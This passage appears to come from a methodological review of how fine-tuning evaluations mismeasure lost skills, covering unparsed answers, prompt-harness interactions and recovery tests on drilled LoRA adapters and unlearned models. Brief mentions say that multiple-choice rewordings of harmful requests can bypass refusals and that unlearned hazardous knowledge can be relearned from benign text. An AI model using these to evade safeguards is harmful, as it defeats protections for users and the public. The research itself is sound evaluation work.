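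Two of the datasets trained models to give extremely short answers. ARC has school science questions with one-letter answers, and BoolQ has reading questions answered True or False. Models tuned on these often replied to the safety questions in the same way. When the researchers asked a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned on BoolQ for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE". Llama Guard marked the reply unsafe, the same label it gave the untuned model's list of tips.

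After tuning on ARC, the share of replies marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Much of that rise must be spurious, because a single-letter reply can't help anyone commit a crime. An evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, because tuning the 4B model on BoolQ instead lowered its unsafe share to 5.2%.

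Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that the judge mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety, and that "safe" would have been a better label. That label seems right for the reply, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Answering a dangerous request with "B" is neither help nor a refusal, and we don't know what the model would do if someone got it to write sentences again. The evaluator should record such a reply as unreadable and draw no conclusion about safety from it.

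They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, with every safety score. In their results, the unsafe share rose with perplexity. Checking perplexity is an easy way to spot likely gibberish, though it could miss a fluent reply that ignored the question. They also suggest rewriting safety questions to match the format of the tuning data. But they cite evidence that multiple-choice versions of harmful requests can bypass refusals, so the rewritten test may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

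### Bounds for unreadable answers

An evaluator can bound the effect of unparsed answers on the score without reading any outputs. Suppose a model answers N questions, and the harness marks R answers right and fails to parse U others. If the harness correctly graded the answers it could parse, then grading every answer correctly would give a score between R/N (if all the unparsed answers are wrong) and (R + U)/N (if they are all right).

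The BBH counts from Shi and colleagues, pooled over the six settings, show how wide the range can get.

| 1,620 answers each | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Lower bound | Upper bound | Readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1,154 | 370 | 96 | 71.2% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| After tuning | 571 | 328 | 721 | 35.2% | 79.8% | 63.5% |

To bound the change, we compare the untuned models' worst case with the tuned models' best, and vice versa. The change lies between a fall of 41.9 points and a rise of 8.5. The counts therefore make it likely, but don't prove, that tuning reduced the number of right answers. Even if all 96 unreadable answers from the untuned models were wrong, 583 (81%) of the tuned models' 721 unreadable answers would have to be right to close the gap, but only 64% of their readable answers were.

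Bounds are also useful when the grader fails. Shi and colleagues used three language models as judges to check whether their models had learned the new facts, but the verdicts sometimes gave no valid majority. On the engineering questions, this happened 30 times with their method and 128 times with a variant that replayed text generated without instructions. They calculated that their method's advantage in overall score could be anywhere from −1.6 to +8.7 points, depending on how those cases were decided.

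Evaluators are often tempted to drop the unreadable answers and report accuracy on the rest. This is biased unless the readable and unreadable answers are equally likely to be right:

bias = (share unreadable) × (accuracy when readable − accuracy when unreadable)

In a hypothetical test of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right both before and after tuning, so its true score stays at 60%. Before tuning, the harness can read every answer. After tuning, the model rambles on hard questions, and the harness cannot read 40 of those answers, 12 of which are right. The readable answers are now the 50 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and 48 of these 60 are right. Accuracy among readable answers is 80%, so the model seems to have improved by 20 points even though its true score has not changed.

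This bias is milder in Singh's case. Of the 383 responses that the strict pattern could read, 232 were right, or 60.6%, against 56.6% for all 1,000 under the looser extractor. The bias can also go the other way. If a tuned model gives only a letter on some questions and works through others in prose, the answers that the harness can't read may be its best ones. Keeping only the questions on which both models' answers were readable compares the models on the same questions, but those questions may be unusually easy.

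### Auditing a drop

To audit the grading, the evaluator sorts the saved outputs of the original and tuned models on the same questions into right, wrong, refused, cut off and otherwise unreadable. The evaluator also compares the two models' parse rates, meaning the share of outputs from which the harness extracted an answer. A sharp fall after tuning is a reason to distrust the headline score, while a steady rate is reassuring but not conclusive, since the harness may be extracting the wrong part of the output.

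The next step is to run a second extractor over the same texts, for both models. The evaluator should settle the extractor's rules before seeing which model they favour. The extractor should also work without the answer key, as the BBH extractor of Shi and colleagues does, because one that is given the answer 8 will match an 8 anywhere in the working. If all the disagreements between the two extractors go the same way, as Singh's 91 did, the stricter rule is probably missing answers. If they go both ways, someone has to read the disputed texts, because loose rules also make mistakes, as one of Verma's did.

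The evaluator then draws a random sample of unreadable outputs from each model to be read by hand, plus a smaller sample of readable ones to catch misreadings. The reader should not know which model wrote each output and should record the answer it gives before looking at the key. If a share q of n sampled unreadable outputs turns out to be right, the estimated score is (R + qU)/N, with a standard error of about (U/N)√(q(1 − q)/n). For example, if someone read 100 of the 721 unreadable BBH outputs and found 40 right, the tuned models' estimated score would be 53%, give or take 4 points. This would take an afternoon and narrow the range of possible scores from 45 points to about 9.

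Few people can tell by reading code whether it will pass its tests, so the evaluator can instead strip the tags, correct indentation that is off by the same amount on every line, and run the tests again. In their programming test, Shi and colleagues remove shared indentation from complete functions before running them. The repairs have to be mechanical and the same for both models. Correcting a variable name, for example, would solve part of the problem for the model.

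### Is following a format an ability?

One can reasonably object to giving credit for correct answers that the grader could not read. The Django prompts specified exactly what to return, and GPT-5 solved 84.7% of the method-generation tasks with the same prompts and parser, so the format requirement was fair. A programmer whose editor inserts the model's output straight into a file cannot use correct code wrapped in tags. Under the user-centred definition of Thede and colleagues, that model has forgotten something, even if its weights still hold the ability to write the code.

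Format failures are not always superficial. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared language models trained to handle images with their text-only counterparts. The image-trained models did worse mainly on tasks with exact output rules. The researchers trace the loss to the attention sink, a position early in the text that receives much of the network's attention and seems to stabilize the rest. Image training weakened the sink in some models. Across six pairs, the strength of the sink in the text-only model ranked the losses on IFEval almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). However, six pairs is a small sample, and models from the same family share much besides their sinks. Even with flexible extraction, which accepts answers in more formats, Qwen2.5-VL scored 14.3 points below its text-only counterpart on GSM8K, so some of what looks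 like a format problem may be damage to reasoning.

The objection is a good reason to report two scores, one under the strict format and one after the audit. A developer who is plugging the model into other software needs the strict score, while a claim that tuning damaged the model's arithmetic or programming has to rest on the audited one. If the model was told the format rule, breaking it is a failure to follow instructions and should be reported separately. But enforcing a ban on dollar signs that appears only in the grader's code measures nothing a user would care about. SWE-agent-LM-7B's score of 5.9% is the right one for someone who needs bare code. The model may be a good deal better for someone willing to delete a few tags, but the published error counts aren't enough to work out how much better.

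## Prompts and harnesses that suit one model and not another

Better grading doesn't help when the prompt or the surrounding software keeps a model from writing a good answer. In a before-and-after comparison, this may happen to only one of the two models, because fine-tuning changes prompt compatibility, meaning how well a prompt format suits a model's training.

A prompt that is equally hard for both models does little harm. To see why, write the score of model m under harness h as a sum:

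S(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

Here μ is the average over both models and every harness considered, a(m) is the model's overall advantage, and b(h) is how easy the harness is for models in general. The last term, c(m, h), is the extra help or hindrance that this harness gives this model. Statisticians call a and b main effects and c an interaction. If an evaluator tests both models under the same harness and subtracts, b(h) cancels:

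change = [a(tuned) − a(original)] + [c(tuned, h) − c(original, h)]

If a vague prompt lowers both models' scores by 10 points, the difference between the scores stays the same, unless a score hits zero. An interaction, where a prompt or harness suits one model better than the other, does alter that difference, and an evaluator with only one harness can't separate it from a real change in the model. Measuring the interaction takes at least two harnesses, with both models tested under each.

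### A coding model with and without its scaffold

Shibaev and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Django method-generation task. In the plain version, the prompt contained the source file and the model replied with the missing method. In the other version, the model worked inside a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent by issuing commands and reading the results. It received a description of the method and the path to the file, and had to open the file itself. It had ten steps and could submit once. If it ran out of steps, the scaffold submitted automatically. The tuned models were SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B.

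| Methods solved (%) | Plain prompt | Scaffold, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original | 52.92 | 0.0 |
| 7B model, tuned | 5.85 | 24.51 |
| *Change for 7B* | *−47.07* | *+24.51* |
| 32B model, original | 64.07 | 8.59 |
| 32B model, tuned | 66.57 | 39.62 |
| *Change for 32B* | *+2.50* | *+31.03* |

For the 7B pair, tuning changed the score by −47.07 points with the plain prompt and +24.51 points with the scaffold, a difference of about 71.6 points. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would report that tuning had severely damaged the model, while one who used only the scaffold would report that tuning had taught it to program, even though the original can clearly write Django methods.

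The 7B results also cross, with each version scoring higher under one condition. This makes the interaction unusually secure, because stretching the scale can't change which version scores higher. It can change the size of an interaction, since a percentage point near zero may represent a bigger difference in skill than one near 50%. The 32B results don't cross, so the 28.5-point interaction there is easier to dispute.

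The step limit explains part of it. With 75 steps instead of ten, the tuned 32B model rose from 39.62% to 63.51%, close to its score with the plain prompt. The researchers could not afford to rerun the other three models, so we don't know whether the original 7B model scored zero because it was slow or because it couldn't operate the scaffold. Unlike the plain prompt, the scaffold also requires the model to find its way around the files, so it partly tests a different skill, which the tuned models had practised.

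### Dependence on the training prompt

Developers often use one prompt template for all of their tuning data, so a tuned model may come to depend on it. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system that reads about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. On 11 past cases with known outcomes, the paper's LoRA-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 73% with the application's prompt and 0% with a generic prompt asking for a verdict. Of the three models tested this way, including the untuned Qwen3-32B, the tuned model scored highest with the application's prompt and lowest with the generic one.

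Eleven cases are enough to show that the swing is real, but far too few to estimate how big it would be on other cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 39% to 94% for 8 right out of 11, and from 0% to 28% for none out of 11, so they don't overlap. Some of the swing also comes from grading. Under the generic prompt, the models invented labels such as "delay_release", which any reader would take to mean "delay", but the scorer accepted only the five listed words.

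An unsuitable prompt can also lower the original model's score, making tuning seem to teach more than it did. Khedar and colleagues tuned five models with the same recipe and tested each on 50 cases before and after. Llama-3-8B rose from 16% to 60%. The training data contained none of the cases, and 16% is below the 20% that guessing would give, so the untuned model was probably misreading the prompt. In *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a system that tunes small models automatically, a base Llama model went from 5.3% to 61.3% on ARC's harder science questions during a phase labelled "format learning". The 5.3% is far below what guessing would give, so it is a poor measure of how much science the base model knew.

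Training on one template does not always create dependence on it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used a single template to train 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, then tested them on three rewordings, one of which opened with an irrelevant remark about the weather. Every tuned model varied less across the four versions than its untuned counterpart, and its worst result still beat the untuned model's best. In other cases, the prompt changes only the size of the difference between models. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking. Adding the chat template changed the tuned models' margin, in two cases by a lot, but they stayed ahead at every model size.

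Most research on prompt sensitivity compares unrelated models, so it doesn't show how often tuning makes a model more dependent on its prompt. A tuned model that is less sensitive to its prompt than some other model may have been less sensitive before tuning too. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same model on a fixed set of paraphrased instructions before and after tuning.

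### The same weights under 26 harnesses

Ordinary harness choices can change a model's score a lot, even when its weights stay the same. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on MMLU in four configurations, which gave 77.2%, 75.2%, 75.8% and 21.1%. The lowest score came from using a chat template and scoring the options by probability. The 75.8% configuration also scored by probability, but after a plain prompt with five solved examples, so the method failed only in combination with the chat template. Verma also put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

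*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) made a much larger comparison. Twelve instruction-tuned models answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, all of which resemble setups that evaluators use. Twenty-four configurations asked for a written answer, combining four prompt formats with six orders of the options. The other two scored each option by its probability. Gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the configuration.

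Parupudi calls an item config-fragile for a model if the model gets it right under some of the 26 configurations and wrong under others, and robust if the model gets it right under all of them or wrong under all of them. On average, 85% of the answers that a model got right under the reference configuration (lettered options in their original order, with a written answer) turned wrong under at least one other. The ranking also changed, with four of the 12 models coming first under at least one configuration, although two of them led by three items or fewer. The other two had solid leads. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations that used two of the lettered formats, and Qwen3-14b won all six that numbered the options. Replacing letters with numbers thus helped Qwen3-14b relative to Gemma4-31b, so the effect of the format depended on the model rather than only making the prompt harder.

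The paper's boldest claim is that fragile items account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours on the leaderboard. On the items that both models answer robustly, the two are practically tied. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models is "not identified" by the items they answer stably, which means the leaderboard order comes from answers that another harness could have reversed.

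This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the definition of a robust item makes a tie likely. Suppose one model knows an answer and the other guesses afresh under each configuration. The item counts as robust only if the second model guesses wrong all 26 times, which has a probability of 0.75²⁶, or about 0.06%. Almost every such item would be classed as fragile, despite the real difference in knowledge. Even a model that knows the answer would get all 26 right only about 26% of the time if it slipped on a random 5% of attempts. Real guesses and slips are not independent across configurations, so these figures are illustrative, but adding configurations can only shrink the robust set.

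The scores for whole configurations are easier to interpret. For 10 of the 12 models, the best configuration beat the reference by no more than 1.5 percentage points, while for all 12 the worst fell 15 to 57 points below it. If the reference is a sensible prompt, changing the harness can lower the score a lot but rarely raises it much. That is a good reason to distrust a surprisingly low score more than a surprisingly high one.

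### How much is really grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most apparent prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers by conventional methods and then with a language model that judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. Switching to the language-model judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts from 0.28 to 0.005 on ARC's harder questions. For the four open models, it raised the average rank correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92, so the models finished in nearly the same order whichever prompt they got. Stability was almost the same under both methods on a mathematics benchmark where the conventional grader already recognized equivalent expressions, which supports the idea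 that rigid scoring caused the apparent sensitivity elsewhere.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In Parupudi's results, the scoring method did more damage than the prompt format or the order of the options. The harness also cut written answers off at eight tokens, accepted only exact matches and marked any answer it couldn't read as wrong. Parupudi's design can therefore show how far a published score might move under another common setup, but not how often the model's underlying answer changed.

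Hua and colleagues come closer to measuring that, but on multiple-choice tests they changed two things at once. The conventional method scored answers by option probabilities, so when they introduced the judge, they also switched to written answers. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the lenient grading and how much from letting the models write.

A model's average score can also stay steady across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. People read one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that prompts hardly matter. That is fair for the average score, where the changes mostly cancel out, but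 an evaluator looking for the particular questions that tuning has damaged would find that the prompt affects correctness on about a quarter of those tested.

Neither study compared a model before and after tuning. Both used general-purpose chat models, whose training on varied instructions probably makes them the least likely to depend on one prompt. The steadiness that Hua and colleagues found may therefore not extend to a model tuned on one company's template or one scaffold. In the Django comparison, lenient grading would help the tuned 7B model with the plain prompt, since many of its failures there were formatting errors. It would probably do little for the original model's score of zero in the scaffold, where the model more likely never produced a working submission. It makes sense to fix the grading first and then measure how much of the interaction remains.

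### Which score to report

Evaluators can compare models using one fixed prompt, an average over several prompts, each model's native prompt (the format its developer intended), or the best prompt they can find for each model. These methods measure different things, and the Django results show how widely their outcomes can differ.

| What the evaluator compares | Question it answers | Change for 7B | Change for 32B |
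|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: plain prompt | What would happen if a user of this prompt switched models? | −47.1 | +2.5 |
| Fixed: scaffold | What would happen if a user of this scaffold switched models? | +24.5 | +31.0 |
| Average of the two | Which model does better across these conditions? | −11.3 | +16.8 |
| Native | Which does better when used as its developer intended? | −28.4 | −24.5 |
| Best of the two | Which can do more, if the user picks the better condition? | −28.4 | +2.5 |

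**A fixed prompt** is the right choice for a company that can't change its software and wants to know whether to install the new model. It is a poor basis for saying that a model has lost an ability, because the interaction goes straight into the result. Adding questions doesn't help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) works this out for models scored by several automated judges, and the same algebra applies to prompts. If two models take the same N questions under the same P prompts, the error variance of the difference between their average scores is

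2 × (σ²_prompt / P + σ²_question / N + σ²_rest / PN)

where σ_prompt is the standard deviation of the model-by-prompt interaction, σ_question is its counterpart for questions, and σ_rest covers everything else. If σ_prompt is 4 points, one prompt leaves a standard error of at least 5.7 points on the difference, even with a million questions. Sixteen prompts bring that part of the error down to 1.4 points. Running one prompt repeatedly doesn't help either, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, because the interaction stays the same from run to run.

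**An average over prompts** makes sense only if the prompts are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to have the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. By that standard, an evaluator may average over paraphrases but should report different scoring methods separately. A plain prompt and a scaffold are not paraphrases, so the averages in the table depend on an arbitrary decision to weight each condition equally.

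A small addition to a prompt can change what it tests. When Khedar and colleagues added definitions of the five actions to their application's prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80% on the 50 cases and their tuned Qwen3-32B rose from 62% to 78%. The tuned model's lead of 16 points became a deficit of 2, which is too small to mean anything with 50 cases. Averaging the two results would obscure the fact that the tuned model's lead depended on Claude not being given the meanings of the action labels.

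Averages also hide the spread. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose estimating the whole distribution of scores across a pool of prompts. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile what an expert at writing prompts could get, and the 5th percentile what an inexperienced user might see. Testing every question under 100 prompts would be expensive, so they test a small, balanced sample of prompt–question pairs and fit a model to the results. In its simplest form,

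P(correct answer to question j under prompt i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(eᵢ − dⱼ)))

where eᵢ is how easy prompt i makes the test and dⱼ is how difficult question j is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. To estimate a prompt's score, the method uses the actual grades for the questions it asked and the predicted probabilities for the rest. More elaborate versions predict eᵢ from the prompt's text. On MMLU, the method estimated the distribution over 100 prompts for about the cost of running two of them in full, although the extremes needed more data than the median.

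Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 prompts. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores varied fairly little across prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within single subjects, the best and worst prompts were typically about 10 points apart, and the best prompt differed between models. An evaluator could estimate the distribution of scores across prompts before and after tuning, and see whether tuning had lowered the whole distribution or only its bottom end. If the median falls but the 95th percentile does not, the model has probably become more sensitive to prompts, and there is less reason to think it has lost the ability.

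**Native prompts** come closest to real use. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) gave base models plain text and their aligned counterparts a chat template for its main comparison, then swapped the formats as a check. Without the swap, a difference between the formats could be mistaken for a difference between the models. A model's own format also may not be its best. In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 on one group of tasks in its own chat format and 0.31 in the format of Alpaca, an older model, though the two formats roughly tied on another group. In the table, the tuned 32B model trails by 24.5 points in its native scaffold with ten steps but by only 0.6 with 75, so the evaluator also has to decide how many steps to allow.

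The score from the best prompt is a suitable measure of what a model can do, as long as the evaluator states how much searching was allowed. But that score is inflated, because luck partly determines which prompt scores highest. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of 100 independent scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 62%. If all the prompts are tested on the same questions, their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts on the tuned model and only one on the original could still report an improvement of several points that doesn't exist.

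To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the prompt on half of the questions and report its score on the other half. Both models should get the same pool of prompts and the same budget. The evaluator must also pick one prompt for the whole test, not the best one for each question. Gemma4-31b got 98% of Parupudi's items right under at least one of the 26 configurations, but only 89% under its best single configuration. A model that guessed independently under each configuration would get about 99.9% right by the first measure.

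Comparing models using each one's best prompt removes much of the interaction between prompt and model, but only within the set of prompts tested. If the tuned model still trails under every prompt in the set, the right prompt may be missing, or the ability may be suppressed so deeply that no prompt will bring it back.

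## Tests of whether a missing skill comes back

When no prompt brings a skill back, an evaluator can run a recovery test, which means training the model briefly and seeing how soon the skill returns. Zheng and colleagues used one on invented biographies, but skills are harder to test this way because practice problems may teach the skill again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) faced this difficulty with competition mathematics and at first reached the wrong diagnosis by applying a rule fixed in advance.

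### Three adapters with the same score

Some methods teach a model to reason by training it many times on the same thousand or fewer worked solutions. Sheikh asked whether this repetition does harm that appears only later. The experiments began with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which can work through a problem in a reasoning block, a marked section before its answer. It solves 94.7% of 221 competition problems when it reasons this way, but when it isn't made to do so, it opens the block in only 39% of its answers.

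Sheikh trained three LoRA adapters on the base model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training contained only mathematics that the model could already do. Each adapter received 140 updates of 32 solutions. The *drilled* model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the *once-trained* model on 4,480 solutions once each. The *fresh-solution* model was trained on the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but almost always with a new correct solution. All three ended at about 95%, within a percentage point of each other.

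Sheikh then continued training each adapter on data not chosen to teach mathematics. The mildest stage was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher stages ran for only 20 updates but at three times the learning rate, one on similar instructions and the other on puzzles with answers but no reasoning.

| Problems solved (%) | Before | One pass over instructions | Harsh stage, instructions | Harsh stage, bare answers |
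|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The fresh-solution model practised the same few problems as the drilled model and lost nothing, so the damage seems to come from repeating the texts. The drilled model also lost more than the others when Sheikh repeated the experiment with new sets of solutions, but the size of the effect varied widely. After the harsh instruction stage, the drilled model's loss exceeded the once-trained model's by between 12.6 and 61.1 points, and nothing measured beforehand predicted how large the difference would be.

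Part of the explanation may be that a LoRA correction is a product, BA. One update changes the weights by about

B·ΔA + ΔB·A

where ΔA and ΔB are the steps that training takes in the two thin matrices. The larger A and B already are, the further the same steps move the weights. The drilled adapter's B matrices were about twice as large as the once-trained adapter's, and five updates of the harsh instruction stage moved the drilled weights 2.4 times as far. To remove this difference, Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and started a new one. The drilled model then came through the pass over everyday instructions unharmed, but it still lost 9.3 points in the harsh instruction stage. The size of the matrices therefore can't be the whole explanation.

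### Free and forced accuracy

The scores in the table are forced accuracy. To measure it, Sheikh starts each response with the marker that opens the reasoning block, so the model has to reason before it answers. Free accuracy is the model's score without this added marker.

After the harsh instruction stage, none of the three models opened the reasoning block by itself. Free accuracy fell to between 22.4% and 33.5%. The drilled and once-trained models were 9.7 points apart on free accuracy, but 35.4 points apart when the block was opened for them. Free scoring hid most of the gap because neither model was reasoning, and immediate answers are a poor measure of how well a model would have worked the problem out.

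Opening the reasoning block restored the once-trained model's full score, so that model had only stopped using its ability. Even with the block forced open, 49% of the drilled model's responses after the bare-answer stage ended within 100 tokens, and nearly all ended without closing the block. The grader's requirement for a boxed answer explains only a little of the drilled model's low score. Two in five responses had no box, but accepting a correct final number without one would have raised the score only from 22.5% to 32.2%.

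### Two nudges and a wrong diagnosis

If the drilled model only stops too early, pushing it to continue should bring its accuracy back. Sheikh first tried adding the word "Wait" whenever a response ended in fewer than 1,024 tokens or without a boxed answer. The drilled model's loss exceeded the once-trained model's, and adding "Wait" removed 41% of this extra loss after the harsh instruction stage but only 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. Sheikh had decided beforehand to count the ability as lost if at least half of the extra loss remained. More than half remained after both stages, so the ability counted as lost.

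In a later revision, Sheikh prevented the model from ending its turn until it had closed the reasoning block. After the harsh instruction stage, this recovered 43% of the accuracy the model had lost. It recovered none after the bare-answer stage, where accuracy fell from 23.5% to 19.9%. There the model usually wrote until it hit the token limit, and the median response contained 180 boxed answers.

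The grader counted the last boxed answer, which is a poor rule for a model that cannot stop writing. When Sheikh counted the first boxed answer in those responses instead, 57.5% were right, and the nudge had recovered about half of the loss. Sheikh added this rule after seeing the outputs, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, it suggests that the grading rule was part of the reason the nudge appeared to recover none of the loss.

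### Five updates of training

Sheikh then gave the damaged models a recovery test. The training data were the base model's correct solutions to 640 new problems, none of which appeared in the test. Each update used 32 of them. The recovery fraction after k updates is

R_k = (a_k − a₀) / (a_ref − a₀)

where a₀ is the damaged model's accuracy before the recovery training, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same harsh stage. A value of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means that the damaged model has caught up. For the drilled model after the harsh instruction stage, five updates gave (93.9 − 59.3) / (94.7 − 59.3), or 0.98.

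The table also includes a model that Sheikh had drilled on solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI.

| Forced accuracy (%) after k updates | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled, harsh instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 0.98 |
| Drilled, bare answers | 22.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 0.97 |
| Drilled on gpt-oss solutions, harsh instructions | 33.7 | 76.4 | 87.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.98 |
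| Drilled on gpt-oss solutions, bare answers | 1.1 | 21.6 | 70.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 0.96 |
| Once-trained control, harsh instructions | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 | – |

Five updates contain 160 solutions. That was enough to take one model from 1.1% to 91.5%.

The mathematical solutions might have taught the model mathematics, so Sheikh repeated the test with a format-only set of 640 responses in which the base model had reasoned about general chat requests. Only about 1–1.5% of the requests in the source were mathematical word problems, which would be six to ten of the 640. Twenty updates on this set closed 98% of the gap after the harsh instruction stage and 97% after the bare-answer stage. Sheikh then withdrew the claim that the drilled model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

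An evaluator who refused to change the weights would have reached a different diagnosis. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. Under the definitions used here, an ability that returns after light fine-tuning counts as suppressed.

### From a quick return to a stored skill

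The argument that the mathematics was stored all along has three premises:

1. The skill returned after very little training.
2. The training data could not have taught it.
3. A control model gained little from the same training.

The control rules out the possibility that the extra training raises every model's score, for example by teaching a tidier way to box answers. It also shows that the gap closed because the drilled model improved, not because the once-trained model got worse. But the control already scored 94.7%, so it had almost no room to improve and can't show whether the extra training teaches competition mathematics. A better test of that would use a similar model that had never learned the subject.

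Without such a model, a related skill that the model kept could explain the quick return. A model that had kept its algebra but lost the ability to solve competition problems might relearn it from 160 solutions. The format-only result makes this unlikely. About a tenth of the chat requests involved some calculation, mostly in programming tasks, but these probably couldn't teach a model to solve competition problems if it had forgotten how.

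The format-only data still teach the model to reason inside the block and reach an answer, which may be exactly what the drilled model had lost. The test is therefore good evidence that the mathematical ability survived, but it doesn't show whether the habit of reasoning also survived or was learned again from the 640 examples. Sheikh describes the lost reasoning as suppressed, which is a slightly stronger claim than the recovery test alone supports.

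The training changed only the adapter and left the base weights frozen, so we know independently of the tests that the file still contained both the mathematics and the habit. Deleting the adapter would return the base model, which reasons well and solves 94.7% of the problems once someone opens the block. This lets us check the tests themselves. Two nudges wrongly suggested that the ability was lost, while brief training correctly showed that it remained.

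It is weaker evidence about training that updates all the weights. Sheikh did run the harsh instruction stage on merged models with all weights trainable, and the drilled model fell to 31.8%. But the once-trained model also fell, to 50.0%, and the recovery tests covered only models with continued adapters.

### A skill the base model had to learn

For contrast, Sheikh chose a skill that the base model lacked, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The base model solved 0.2% of the problems within the limit of 2,048 tokens. Sheikh used a conventional program to write worked solutions and trained three models on them with the same schedules as before.

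After 140 updates, the drilled model, which had seen the same texts repeatedly, solved 37.9% of new problems. The fresh-solution and once-trained models, which had seen each text only about once, solved 58.1% and 66.3%. Repeating the texts had mainly made learning less effective. The harsh instruction stage then reduced all three models to below 0.5%.

These results give a rough idea of how many more examples a model needs to learn a skill than to recover one. The once-trained model needed 4,480 worked solutions to get from 0.2% to 66.3%, whereas 160 were enough to restore almost all of the lost mathematics performance. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't establish a general ratio.

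The base model's 0.2% score also understates its ability. In a small check on five problems, with four attempts at each, it got 75% right when it could use 8,192 tokens. It could already multiply in base 7, and the training taught it to do so in fewer tokens. Even in the contrast case, then, the model had a related skill to build on, which presumably made learning faster than it would have been for an entirely new skill.

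Sheikh ran no recovery test on this task, although the right control, an untouched base model, was available. The test would train the base model and the three collapsed models on the same worked solutions and compare how fast they improve. If a collapsed model improved faster than the base model, it must have kept something useful despite scoring near zero. If all four improved at the same rate, there would be much better grounds for calling the skill erased.

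### Relearning after deliberate removal

Most work on recovery comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. After unlearning, as after ordinary fine-tuning, a low score may mean that the model lost the knowledge or that the test failed to elicit it. Brief retraining has often shown that the knowledge was still there.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books and then retrained it on excerpts that left out every sentence naming Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward. More than 70% of such attempts recovered the missing name when the unlearning was shallow, and recovery became harder as the unlearning went deeper. The researchers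 also reversed much of the unlearning of hazardous knowledge using harmless public text that did not contain the answers.

A smaller experiment helps explain why this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", made it unlearn them, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the retrained model produced "Mark" again in every test. When the pair had appeared three times, it did so in 23% of tests, and when the pair had appeared once, it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so retraining on one name also brought back the other. If retraining fails to recover something, the reason may therefore be only that the retraining data had no strong link to it.

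Retraining can restore unlearned answers even when the retraining data is about different people. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions asked for those ten authors' full names. Retraining on other questions about the ten helped little, although these questions contained the missing names. Retraining on questions that asked for other authors' full names worked much better. In one setting it restored missing names after a few updates, while the questions about the ten restored none. As with Sheikh's format-only data, practice in the form of the task helped more than its content would suggest.

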